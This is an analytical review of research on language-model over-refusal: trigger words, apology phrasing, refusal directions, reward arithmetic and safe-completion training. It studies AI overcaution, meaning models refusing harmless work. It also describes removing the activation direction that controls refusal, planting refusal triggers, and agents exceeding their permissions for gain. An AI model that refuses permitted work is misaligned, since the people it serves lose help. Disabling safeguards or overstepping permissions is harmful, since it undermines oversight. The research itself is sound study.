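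To test its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sampled real requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The company says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. It lets users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often search compiled programs, usually without having the source code. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search them.

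Much of this blocking is not over-refusal in the strict sense. Fable turns away a virologist because of Anthropic's policy, and blocking someone who is innocently examining a compiled program is a known effect of Anthropic's safety margin. Of these examples, only stopping a programmer from fixing a known flaw is a mistake. Anthropic's measure of false alarms counts only requests that the filter isn't meant to block, so it can fall to zero while the virologist still gets no help. It is a fair measure of the filter's accuracy, but it undercounts the lawful work that people can't do.

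### Rare, or concentrated among experts?

From these figures, over-refusal seems nearly solved for single questions that are clearly harmless. Anthropic's requests differ from those in XSTest, but rates of about 1.5% or less are far below Llama 2's 38%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a heavy user's review from June, reports that the filters were triggered only by questions about the model's own system card. The review also argues that the alternative to Fable was the older Opus, not an unfiltered Mythos, and that having Opus answer 5% of requests is better than having it answer all of them.

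This is a good argument for most people, but it doesn't help a specialist whose questions nearly all trigger the filter. That person gets Opus either way, and an average across all users doesn't show the difference. So the evidence that the problem has become concentrated in expert fields is strong for biology and cybersecurity, at least on Anthropic's most capable public models. Filters aren't the only cause. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

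The evidence about long conversations is much weaker. Most of it comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used an unusual design and older models. The multi-turn tests in Anthropic's September card simulate users who try to steer the model toward harm, so a low failure rate on them doesn't show how often the model refuses a harmless request late in a conversation.

Records of actual use can understate how often a model refuses harmless requests because they miss people who have given up, much as records of counter-notices miss users who never contested a takedown. Suppose that 50 of a service's 1,000 users are biologists, that everyone sends the same number of requests, and that a filter blocks half of the biologists' requests and nobody else's. The overall block rate is 2.5%. If 40 of the biologists leave, the rate falls to about 0.5%, although the filter hasn't changed. Anthropic's sample of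 cybersecurity requests partly avoids this error because Fable's filters had not yet put off the users who sent them.

Some users don't know that a filter has affected their request. According to paddo, people complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside tester found that the model was the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have received their complaints as reports of a weak model, with no mention of refusals.

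## Experiments on whether refusals follow risk or surface wording

A refusal rate shows how often a model refuses, but not what it is reacting to. A model that won't explain how to kill a Python process may have overestimated the danger, as a cautious hospital lawyer might, or it may have reacted to the word "kill" without estimating the danger at all.

### What each explanation predicts

Refusing is better than answering when the probability of harm exceeds S/(S + H), by the same arithmetic as for punishing speech, where H is now the harm an answer would do and S is the loss from a needless refusal. A model with calibrated judgment would therefore refuse more as either the probability or the size of the harm rose. It would also consider the user's situation, since a nurse asking about overdoses is less likely to misuse the answer than someone who has just threatened a relative.

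A model whose refusals follow risk would also consider how easily the user could find the information elsewhere, because H counts only the harm that the answer adds. If a web search would give the user 90% of the same help, an H of 9S falls to 0.9S, and the refusal threshold rises from 10% to about 53%. Rewording the request without changing its meaning should not change the model's decision.

If refusals follow surface wording, the pattern reverses. New phrasing should change them while the risk stays the same, and higher stakes should not.

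Words are also evidence of risk, which complicates the test. People who write "bomb" presumably mean harm more often than people who write "balloon", so even a well-calibrated model that could read only single words would refuse more of the bomb requests. A fair experiment therefore needs requests whose full meaning makes clear whether they are harmless.

### The harmless parts of harmful requests

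A refusal trigger is a word, phrase or form of question that a model has learned to associate with refusing, whether or not it signals harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers in the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help faking a testimonial video may include the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "make a video", and safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal.

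Xue and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions of each, every one less like the original than the one before. The last version of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

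They tried these requests on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, before and after training it to refuse again:

| Harmless request | Refused before training | After training on refusals alone | After training on refusals and ordinary exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
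| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Every request in the table is harmless, so a calibrated model would answer them all. When the training data included ordinary exchanges, refusals fell as the requests became less like the harmful ones. Removing some of a request's content reduced refusals, but rewording the same content made almost no difference. In this experiment, "surface" therefore has to mean similarity in subject matter, not just alarming words.

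Xue and colleagues then used the triggers to reduce over-refusal, fine-tuning the model on 248 of these harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They compared this with the usual practice of adding about 22,000 general exchanges. With the general exchanges, the model refused 96% of grade-school arithmetic problems and 99.9% of the harder OR-Bench requests. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 1% of the arithmetic problems and 59% of the OR-Bench requests, but it complied with 4.4% of harmful requests on average, compared with 0.5% with the general exchanges.

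The paper's results show that this left this model's refusals above their level before safety training on all five tests, although the paper claims they fell below it. The comparison also makes the improvement look impressive, because a model that refuses nearly all arithmetic is easy to improve on. Still, the matched examples had to be close. On a set of ordinary chat requests, the model refused 21% after training on the closest rewrites, but 55% to 60% after training on the looser ones.

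### What the apology does

Most refusals in safety training consist of an apology and an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests. Only the answers to the harmful requests changed between training runs. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model then answered properly.

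| Training answers to harmful requests | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Apology alone | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Dropping the apology made the models only slightly less safe. On two tests of harmful requests, the models trained on explanations alone complied at most 6% of the time, compared with 3% for those trained on both parts. The safety measure is the less reliable one, because the software that judged harmful answers agreed only moderately with human judges. The pattern also held for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

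The apology's meaning mattered less than how consistently it appeared in training. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", Llama 3.1 answered only 44% of the harmless questions, almost as few as with the apology. The phrase is friendly, but in training it appeared only before warnings. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, this model thanked the user and warned that working with pipes can be dangerous, while the model trained on explanations alone recommended epoxy putty.

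A language model writes one word at a time, so a fixed opening can commit it to a refusal. Llama 3.1's first word in response to XSTest questions was much more predictable after training with apologies than after training with explanations alone. Kim and Kim deleted words from the questions to see which ones most affected the model's response. After training with apologies, the most influential words were risky ones like "kill" in 61% of the questions they inspected and meaningless ones in another 30%. After training with explanations alone, the most influential words carried the question's meaning in 99% of cases.

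In another test, the researchers planted a trigger by training with explanations alone, except that they added the apology to answers about requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". Llama 3.1 then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% without the planted apology. The result for "money" is harder to interpret because the model answered fewer money questions whichever of the five words they chose. To correct for this, each word can be compared with the versions trained on the other four. By that comparison, the planted apology lowered the answer rate by about 11 percentage points on average, although each figure is based on only 50 questions.

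These results are hard to explain as a judgment about risk. Changing a stock phrase in the training answers moved Llama 3.1's score by about 30 points, although the harmful requests, the harmless questions and the real dangers stayed the same. The effect also appeared without any training. When Kim and Kim put a few sample refusals in the prompt of an untuned Llama 3.1, it answered 52% of the harmless questions if the samples included apologies and 81% if they didn't. Nobody had penalized that model for anything, so imitation alone can produce at least some over-refusal.

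### Separating the look-alikes

Lu and colleagues, who traced over-refusal to harmful requests and their look-alikes being too similar inside the model, also tried to make them less similar. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a step before the usual refusal training. Partway through the network, the model represents each request x as a list of numbers, h(x). Using 250 harmless XSTest questions and 500 harmful requests, they trained the earlier layers to push the two groups' lists apart while keeping the later layers fixed. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that

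K(x′, x) ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀQh(x) + a small remainder,

where K is the measure of how far a lesson about request x spreads to request x′, c is a constant and Q is a matrix of weights. Reducing the overlap between the two lists therefore lowers the ceiling on how far a refusal can spread.

With refinement, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench requests after the same refusal training, up from 34%, and Llama 3 answered 85%, up from 59%. Their safety scores fell by one and two points, respectively. Adding the XSTest questions with helpful answers to the refusal training instead raised Qwen only to 53% and left Llama at 59%. Refinement also lowered Llama's score on a difficult science quiz from 56% to 51%. It reduced over-refusal without changing any penalty, which suggests that much of the problem in these models was confusion between similar requests.

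Yuan and colleagues changed the requests rather than the models. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, to find the words that led to a refusal. In 82% of cases, SHAP picked out the word that human annotators had marked. They then had a language model rephrase the requests to avoid those words, and tested the new versions on four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

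Rephrasing eliminated 65% to 85% of the refusals of safe requests, but only 5% to 9% of the refusals of unsafe ones. Wording thus seems to explain most of these models' mistaken refusals but few of their justified ones. However, rephrasing also makes a request clearer. "How do I stop a running program?" would reassure a careful reader as well as one who reacted only to the word "kill".

Alarming words also helped the models recognize some unsafe requests. When Yuan and colleagues made the models pay less attention to these words, compliance with unsafe requests rose by 3 to 15.5 percentage points.

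### What the models represent internally

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2024 Andy Arditi and coauthors averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They called the difference the refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the part of the activations that lay along this direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the same removal cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

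That finding showed how easily someone can switch refusal off, but r could represent either an estimate of danger or a tendency to apologize. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing justified and mistaken refusals together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, and none made the model better at telling requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

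The most relevant experiments are in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They measured the activations of Llama and Qwen models at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. At the end of the request, the activations for harmless requests that the model would go on to refuse resembled those for other harmless requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other refused requests. The models apparently encoded these requests as harmless but refused them anyway.

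Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's refusals follow its assessment of harm by changing its activations. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations for a harmless request along a harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, the model generally still answered "No", even though the same push made it refuse the original request. A model can therefore refuse a request that it still assesses as harmless.

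Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious requests from benign ones by their activations, and the classifiers labeled over-refused requests as malicious. But they read the activations at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations encode refusal rather than harmfulness. They also excluded benign examples that a model might refuse. The classifiers may therefore have learned to detect an upcoming refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, by contrast, reports that the representations of over-refused requests lie among those of accepted ones.

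Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusals in the open model OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgments used much more of its information about right and wrong. Removing the refusal direction ended the refusals and left the accuracy of those judgments almost unchanged. The causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and Llama's refusals appeared to use broader moral information. Even so, the result adds to the evidence that a model can hold more information about a request than its refusal uses.

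Liu, Yu and colleagues found much the same thing by studying only the models' behavior. Chinese-developed models correctly classified political criticism but still refused to help with it.

### Evidence that refusals respond to risk

Refusals depend substantially on meaning, not just wording. Many of the unsafe requests that Yuan and colleagues wrote differ from safe ones by only a few words, such as strangling a person instead of a tangle of Christmas lights. A model that matched alarming verbs would refuse both, but Llama 3.3 refused about 84% of the unsafe requests and very few of the safe ones. The models' answers about sarin also fit calibrated judgment, since any encyclopedia gives its composition. But Qwen2-VL refused many historical questions whose answers are just as easy to look up, which doesn't fit calibrated judgment.

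The evidence on context is weaker. Yuan and colleagues ran their fictional and academic scenarios with and without the preceding conversation. Many of the prompts are unsafe outside their scenario, so a calibrated model should refuse more of them when the context is missing. DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often without it. The other three models fully refused about as often either way, or slightly less often without the context. Most of that context was the models' own earlier answers, so it may have given them little useful information. The small models that refused more when a prompt invoked legal authority also moved in the wrong direction, unless they had reason to doubt the claim.

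DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did best on Yuan and colleagues' safe requests, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model, so it may just have a higher refusal threshold. Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, could lead it either to refuse or to comply. This shows that reasoning affects the decision, though not that it makes the decision more accurate. When Kim and Kim prompted their models to reason first, the apology reduced answers to harmless questions as much as before, with Llama 3.1 answering 41% of them instead of 72%. Those models had no special training in reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that have had such training.

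None of these experiments measures calibration directly. A direct test would present the same request with different background facts, such as whether one user in a thousand or one in ten misuses the answer, and whether that misuse breaks a window or kills someone. The misuse rate at which a model begins to refuse shows how it weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. A threshold of 5% implies that the model treats a harmful answer as 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the threshold were 5% for both the broken window and the death, the model would be responding to the probability of harm but not to its severity.

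The trigger experiments also cover a limited range of models and training methods. Apart from Kim and Kim's check on two larger models, they mostly use open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, often with brief, crude refusal training. Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 answered 85% of the XSTest questions, more than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base, and Anthropic's 2026 models refuse very few clearly harmless requests. The experiments explain the effects of simple refusal training well, but they may not explain the refusals that remain in the strongest models, particularly when a request is ambiguous.

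### A middle position

Both explanations could be partly right. Lopsided training might make refusing cheap, and surface cues might then determine which harmless requests a model refuses. One can write this as a rule under which the model refuses when

a × (estimated risk) + b × (resemblance to refused examples) > t.

The weight on surface wording, b, is zero for a model with calibrated judgment, and the weight on risk, a, is zero for a model that only matches surface wording. In between, both weights are above zero, and the balance of penalties and examples sets the refusal threshold, t.

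This fits most of the evidence. The models clearly respond to risk, since they refuse far more unsafe requests than safe ones, but also to how closely a request resembles a harmful one. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, training on refusals alone did not penalize refusing, and the model refused nearly everything, even requests that bore little resemblance to the harmful examples. When the training also included ordinary exchanges, which taught the model to answer some requests, refusals became less common and depended more on resemblance.

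Their reinforcement learning version, which replaced the model answers with a rule-based reward, is more suggestive. After training with the general exchanges, the model refused no arithmetic problems and 2% of database questions, but it refused 98% of the harder OR-Bench requests, which sound dangerous.

The claim about penalties is the weak point. Changing the mix of examples changes both what a model imitates and the penalty for refusing, and Kim and Kim's sample refusals had an effect without any penalty. An experiment would have to change the penalty while keeping the examples the same to separate the effect of penalties from that of imitation.

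Researchers could adapt Kim and Kim's planted triggers to test whether refusals follow risk or surface wording. They could take a neutral subject, such as gardening, and make it common among the harmful requests that a model learns to refuse. They would then use reinforcement learning to train several copies of the model on identical requests, giving each copy a different penalty for harmful answers. They would test every copy on new requests, with and without gardening, at several stated levels of risk.

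| Explanation | Effect of raising the stated risk | Effect of mentioning gardening | Effect of a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judgment | More refusals | None | More refusals, starting with the riskiest requests |
| Surface wording | None | More refusals | Little change |
| Middle position | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals, especially of harmless gardening requests |

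The last column matters most. If a larger penalty made the model refuse gardeners before people with riskier requests on other subjects, the penalty would be causing the extra caution and the planted cue would determine which users it affected. The experiment should include a large reasoning model because there is the least existing evidence on those models.

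## Training experiments that change the cost of refusing

Developers run a rough version of this experiment whenever they retrain a model with new scoring rules. They seldom hold everything else fixed, and many report only one of the two errors, but several have changed the penalty for refusing and published the results.

### The refusal threshold

Four numbers describe a simple scoring scheme. A model gains b for answering a harmless request and loses r for refusing it. It loses C for answering a harmful request and gains s for refusing it. If a request has probability p of being harmful, the expected scores are

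answering: (1 − p)b − pC

refusing: ps − (1 − p)r

Answering scores better when (1 − p)(b + r) is larger than p(C + s), which means

p < (b + r)/(b + r + C + s).

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold S/(S + H) again, with S (for needless refusals) and H (for harmful answers) each split into a reward and a penalty.

| b | r | C | s | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
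| 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5% |

Raising the penalty for harmful answers from 9 to 99 cuts the threshold to 1%. Adding a helpfulness cost, here a penalty of 10 for needless refusals, brings it back to 10%. Adding 10 to b instead would have the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the sums. A reward for correct refusals also makes a model more cautious, even though it adds no penalty (last row).

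A low threshold is excessive only if the penalties don't match the actual harms. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, a model should refuse at a 1% chance of harm, even though 99 of every 100 requests at that level are harmless. If a harmful answer is only nine times as bad, a model with a 1% threshold wrongly refuses every request whose chance of harm is between 1% and 10%. A single value of C for all subjects will be wrong for some of them, since helping a burglar pick a lock is much less serious than helping someone make a nerve agent.

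The mix of training requests can matter as much as the penalties. Suppose half of training requests are harmful, compared with 1% of real ones, and a certain phrase is equally common in harmful and harmless requests. A request with that phrase is then harmful 50% of the time in training but 1% of the time in real use. If b and C are both 1, and r and s are zero, answering and refusing such a request score the same on average in training. The model is then as cautious about the phrase as it would be if C were 99 and the training mix were realistic.

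### Graders who disagree

Training penalizes answers that graders judge harmful, and graders can be wrong. Suppose the reward for a harmless answer, b, is 1, the penalty for a harmful one, C, is 9, and graders wrongly penalize one harmless answer in ten. Answering a harmless request then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as refusing it. If graders make this mistake any more often, refusing scores better. The opposite mistake doesn't offset this, because if graders wrongly approve one harmful answer in ten, answering a harmful request still loses 8 points on average. So even if graders make both mistakes equally often, training can favor refusing because the penalty is much larger than the reward.

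Disagreement on this scale is common. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers comparing answers for safety agreed with one another 66.5% of the time. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI labeled the same requests by software and by hand. The human labels differed for 15% of the requests that the software classed as ones a model should answer.

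The remedy depends on why graders disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes operational failures, which call for better training and quality control, from ambiguous policies. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. Voting helps with careless mistakes. If three graders each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority errs 2.8% of the time. But when vague wording leads most graders to the same overcautious reading, voting doesn't help, and someone has to rewrite the policy.

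Mu and colleagues also tested the effect of bad grading. They trained a model with automated graders of four sizes, which judged whether simple statements about an answer were true, such as that it contained an apology. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. As the graders improved, the model refused fewer harmless requests, while its safety stayed about the same. This supports the argument that bad grading causes over-refusal, but the smallest grader's errors were not just random noise, since 44% is worse than guessing on yes-or-no statements. The researchers' explanation is that weak graders mainly encouraged refusal.

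### Penalizing harm

Anthropic encountered this problem in its early assistants. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two kinds of conversation. Crowdworkers either asked for help and picked the better of two answers, or tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Many of the models trained on this data gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure.

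Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a harmful request, and it is much easier to learn than being useful. Because the crowdworkers had picked the worse answers, the models also learned what to avoid without seeing a good response to a harmful request. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness requests, which changes the mix of training data but not the penalties. They published no refusal rates from before and after the change.

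Safe RLHF replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and trained one model to predict helpfulness, R, and another to predict harm, which they called cost. The language model then had to earn the highest average R while keeping its average cost below a set limit. In practice it maximized

R − λ × cost,

where λ rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. Here λ does the work of C, but the training procedure sets it. The developer decides how much harm to allow instead of what each harmful answer should cost.

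Over three rounds of this training, with new adversarial requests added after the first, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. For comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above improved safety but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight. This is direct evidence that the size of the penalty matters, but only indirect evidence about refusals, because the study gives no false-refusal rate and an answer can be unhelpful in many ways besides refusing.

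A limit on average cost also permits an occasional very harmful answer if the rest are safe enough. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every answer, then relaxed it to an average because the stricter version was hard to guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee even the average. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that related algorithms converge, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep every version of the model within the limits during training. A model that refused everything could satisfy limits like these, so the reward for helpfulness still has to prevent needless refusals.

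### Charging for needless refusals

The clearest evidence about losses in helpfulness comes from an accident at OpenAI. For each training request, annotators collected four answers, rated them from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal answer. The language model learned to imitate the ideal answers, and a reward model learned from the ratings. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained this way had a perfect safety score and refused every harmless request in their test set.

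The team traced this to missing examples. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, so the language model lost almost no reward by refusing. The safety examples had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the data. The team then replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each harmless request with a refusal, and trained again.

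| OpenAI's training data or reward | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety ratings, first attempt | 0% | 100% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based rewards | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The correction cut the rate of false refusals by 84 percentage points and raised the rate of harmful answers by about one point. It also comes close to separating the effect of penalties from the effect of imitation, because it changed only answers that were not ideal. The answers that the model imitated presumably stayed the same while the score for refusing fell. The correction was a repair rather than a planned experiment, and it compares only one pair of training runs, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

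Rule-based rewards penalize unwarranted refusals more directly. Mu and colleagues broke their policy into short statements that a grader can check, such as whether an answer refuses, judges the user or contains forbidden content. The total reward is the usual helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of the grader's estimates. A model that refuses a request it should answer under the policy therefore loses reward even if the reward model was trained on few examples of bad refusals.

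The rule-based model's refusal rate on harmless requests was about 10.5 percentage points lower than that of the model trained on the corrected human ratings, but it gave harmful answers to about 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Which model is better depends on how often people ask for harmful things. If 1 in 100 sensitive requests is harmful, then among 10,000 of them the rule-based model would give about five more harmful answers and about 1,040 fewer needless refusals. That is an improvement unless a harmful answer is more than about 200 times as bad as a needless refusal. These figures came from software similar to the grader used in training, which could make the rule-based model look better than it is. But its results were slightly better on both measures in a smaller test with human judges, with 2.7% harmful answers and 3.0% needless refusals.

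One further comparison tests the threshold formula. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, −1/3 for an unacceptable but harmless one, such as a needless refusal, and −1 for forbidden content. A needless refusal then costs 4/3 and a harmful answer costs 2, which implies a threshold of (4/3)/(4/3 + 2), or 40%. The separate helpfulness score favors answering, so it pushes the threshold higher. Multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten makes the helpfulness score matter less and should bring the threshold back down toward 40%. In a medium-sized model, harmful answers fell from 3.8% to 1.4% and false refusals rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, as the formula predicts. (The paper's table of these results seems to have two column labels swapped. The figures here follow its text.)

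### Grading the answer

In 2025, OpenAI changed what it scored in training. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile that approach was. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound in two ways. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

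OpenAI's alternative, used in GPT-5, is to train for safe completions. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining the risks and suggesting safe alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior, so that what a model may say depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the request sought advice on wrongdoing. For example, a model may now describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give instructions.

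This scoring treats refusals very differently. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1, and its safety score is 0 if the request is harmful and 1 otherwise. Its average score is then 1 − p, where p is the probability that the request is harmful. A refusal that suggests good alternatives might score 0.4, so the full answer does better until p reaches 60%. A refusal that offers no help scores about zero. A safe partial answer, which is the behavior OpenAI wanted, does better than the full answer once p exceeds 30% if it scores 0.7. Minor violations lose only part of the safety score, much as incremental damages in the Craswell and Calfee model remove the jump in the penalty at the line.

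Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the old version's. Human judges, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old one. The judges found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

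The study doesn't report false refusals separately. Bare refusals get the lowest helpfulness score, so a large drop in them would have raised the average for harmless requests, but that average rose only a little. The model improved mainly in what it offered people whose requests it could not fulfill, which is useful but different from no longer refusing harmless questions.

### Results from 2026

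Several later methods explicitly reward answering. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful request. For a request that merely sounds sensitive, it gives 0.5 for safety and another 1.0 for complying. If these scores simply add up, a needless refusal loses 1.0 point and a harmful answer loses 1.5, so the threshold for refusing is again a 40% chance that the request is harmful. The earlier *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Chinese model Qwen, describes a similar design. It warns that rewarding safety alone can produce blanket refusals, and it adds terms for helpfulness and a low refusal rate.

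Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded a model's reasoning and its answer separately. On harmful requests, the model earned points for exploring how it might comply and more points for ending with a safe answer. The idea is that a model can better judge whether a harmful interpretation of a request is correct after thinking it through. They also trained the model on harmless requests, with a reward for helpfulness, to stop it from always refusing. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal of the open models of its size that they tested, and performed about as well as a seven-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method.

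The strongest recent evidence that a penalty need not cause overcaution comes from AI agents. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used tasks that an agent could finish within its permissions but could gain by exceeding them. Software checked for violations, so grading required little interpretation. With restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training for task success alone lowered this rate to 25.0%, while training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%. With wider permissions, the model trained with the penalty also did more authorized work than the original. The penalty had a clear standard, and an agent that did nothing received no task reward, so the training also discouraged inaction.

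By contrast, *OPIUM* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened refusal in a small Qwen model by altering its activations, without rewarding help. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fully also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method raised the share of full answers to 61.3% but lost most of the safety gain, with harmful compliance at 27.5%.

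### Guessing instead of refusing

The same arithmetic can produce the opposite fault, in which models answer when they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent facts partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might be right, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

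"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing mistakes by t/(1 − t) points and telling the model what t is. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than t confident. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. This matches the first row of the threshold table, with a false answer in place of a harmful one. A developer that penalizes false answers too little and harmful ones too much could end up with a model that guesses at birthdays but refuses harmless chemistry questions.

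Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it, since no single model can be best for every unstated penalty. The same should hold for refusals, since a hospital and a children's website would want different thresholds. However, their argument is about which behavior earns the most points. They didn't retrain a model under the new scoring, and they leave open whether current models would adjust.

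### Habit or fear

Describing refusals as a response to penalties may be misleading, because a trained model may refuse out of habit rather than from fear of prosecution, as the hospital's lawyer does. In the pyrogen example, the published excerpt of o3's reasoning cites a policy against instructions for weapons and concludes that it has to refuse, but doesn't mention any penalty.

This is right about the psychology, but the threshold formula doesn't require fear. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so a model that never represents a penalty can still learn to refuse where refusing scored better in training. OpenAI's accident shows this effect, since a change in scoring cut false refusals from 100% to about 16%.

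The objection matters more for requests unlike those in training. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests even when every training label is correct. For a harmless look-alike request x, they measured the preference for refusing,

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | x),

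where π is the probability the model gives to each response. In Llama 2, training steps on different harmful requests pushed the model in much the same direction, so their effects accumulated. That direction was closer to a refusal of the look-alike than to a helpful answer, and they proved that under this condition a small step on the harmful requests raises m. This is the same kind of spillover as with refusal triggers, and it needs no penalty for answering the look-alike.

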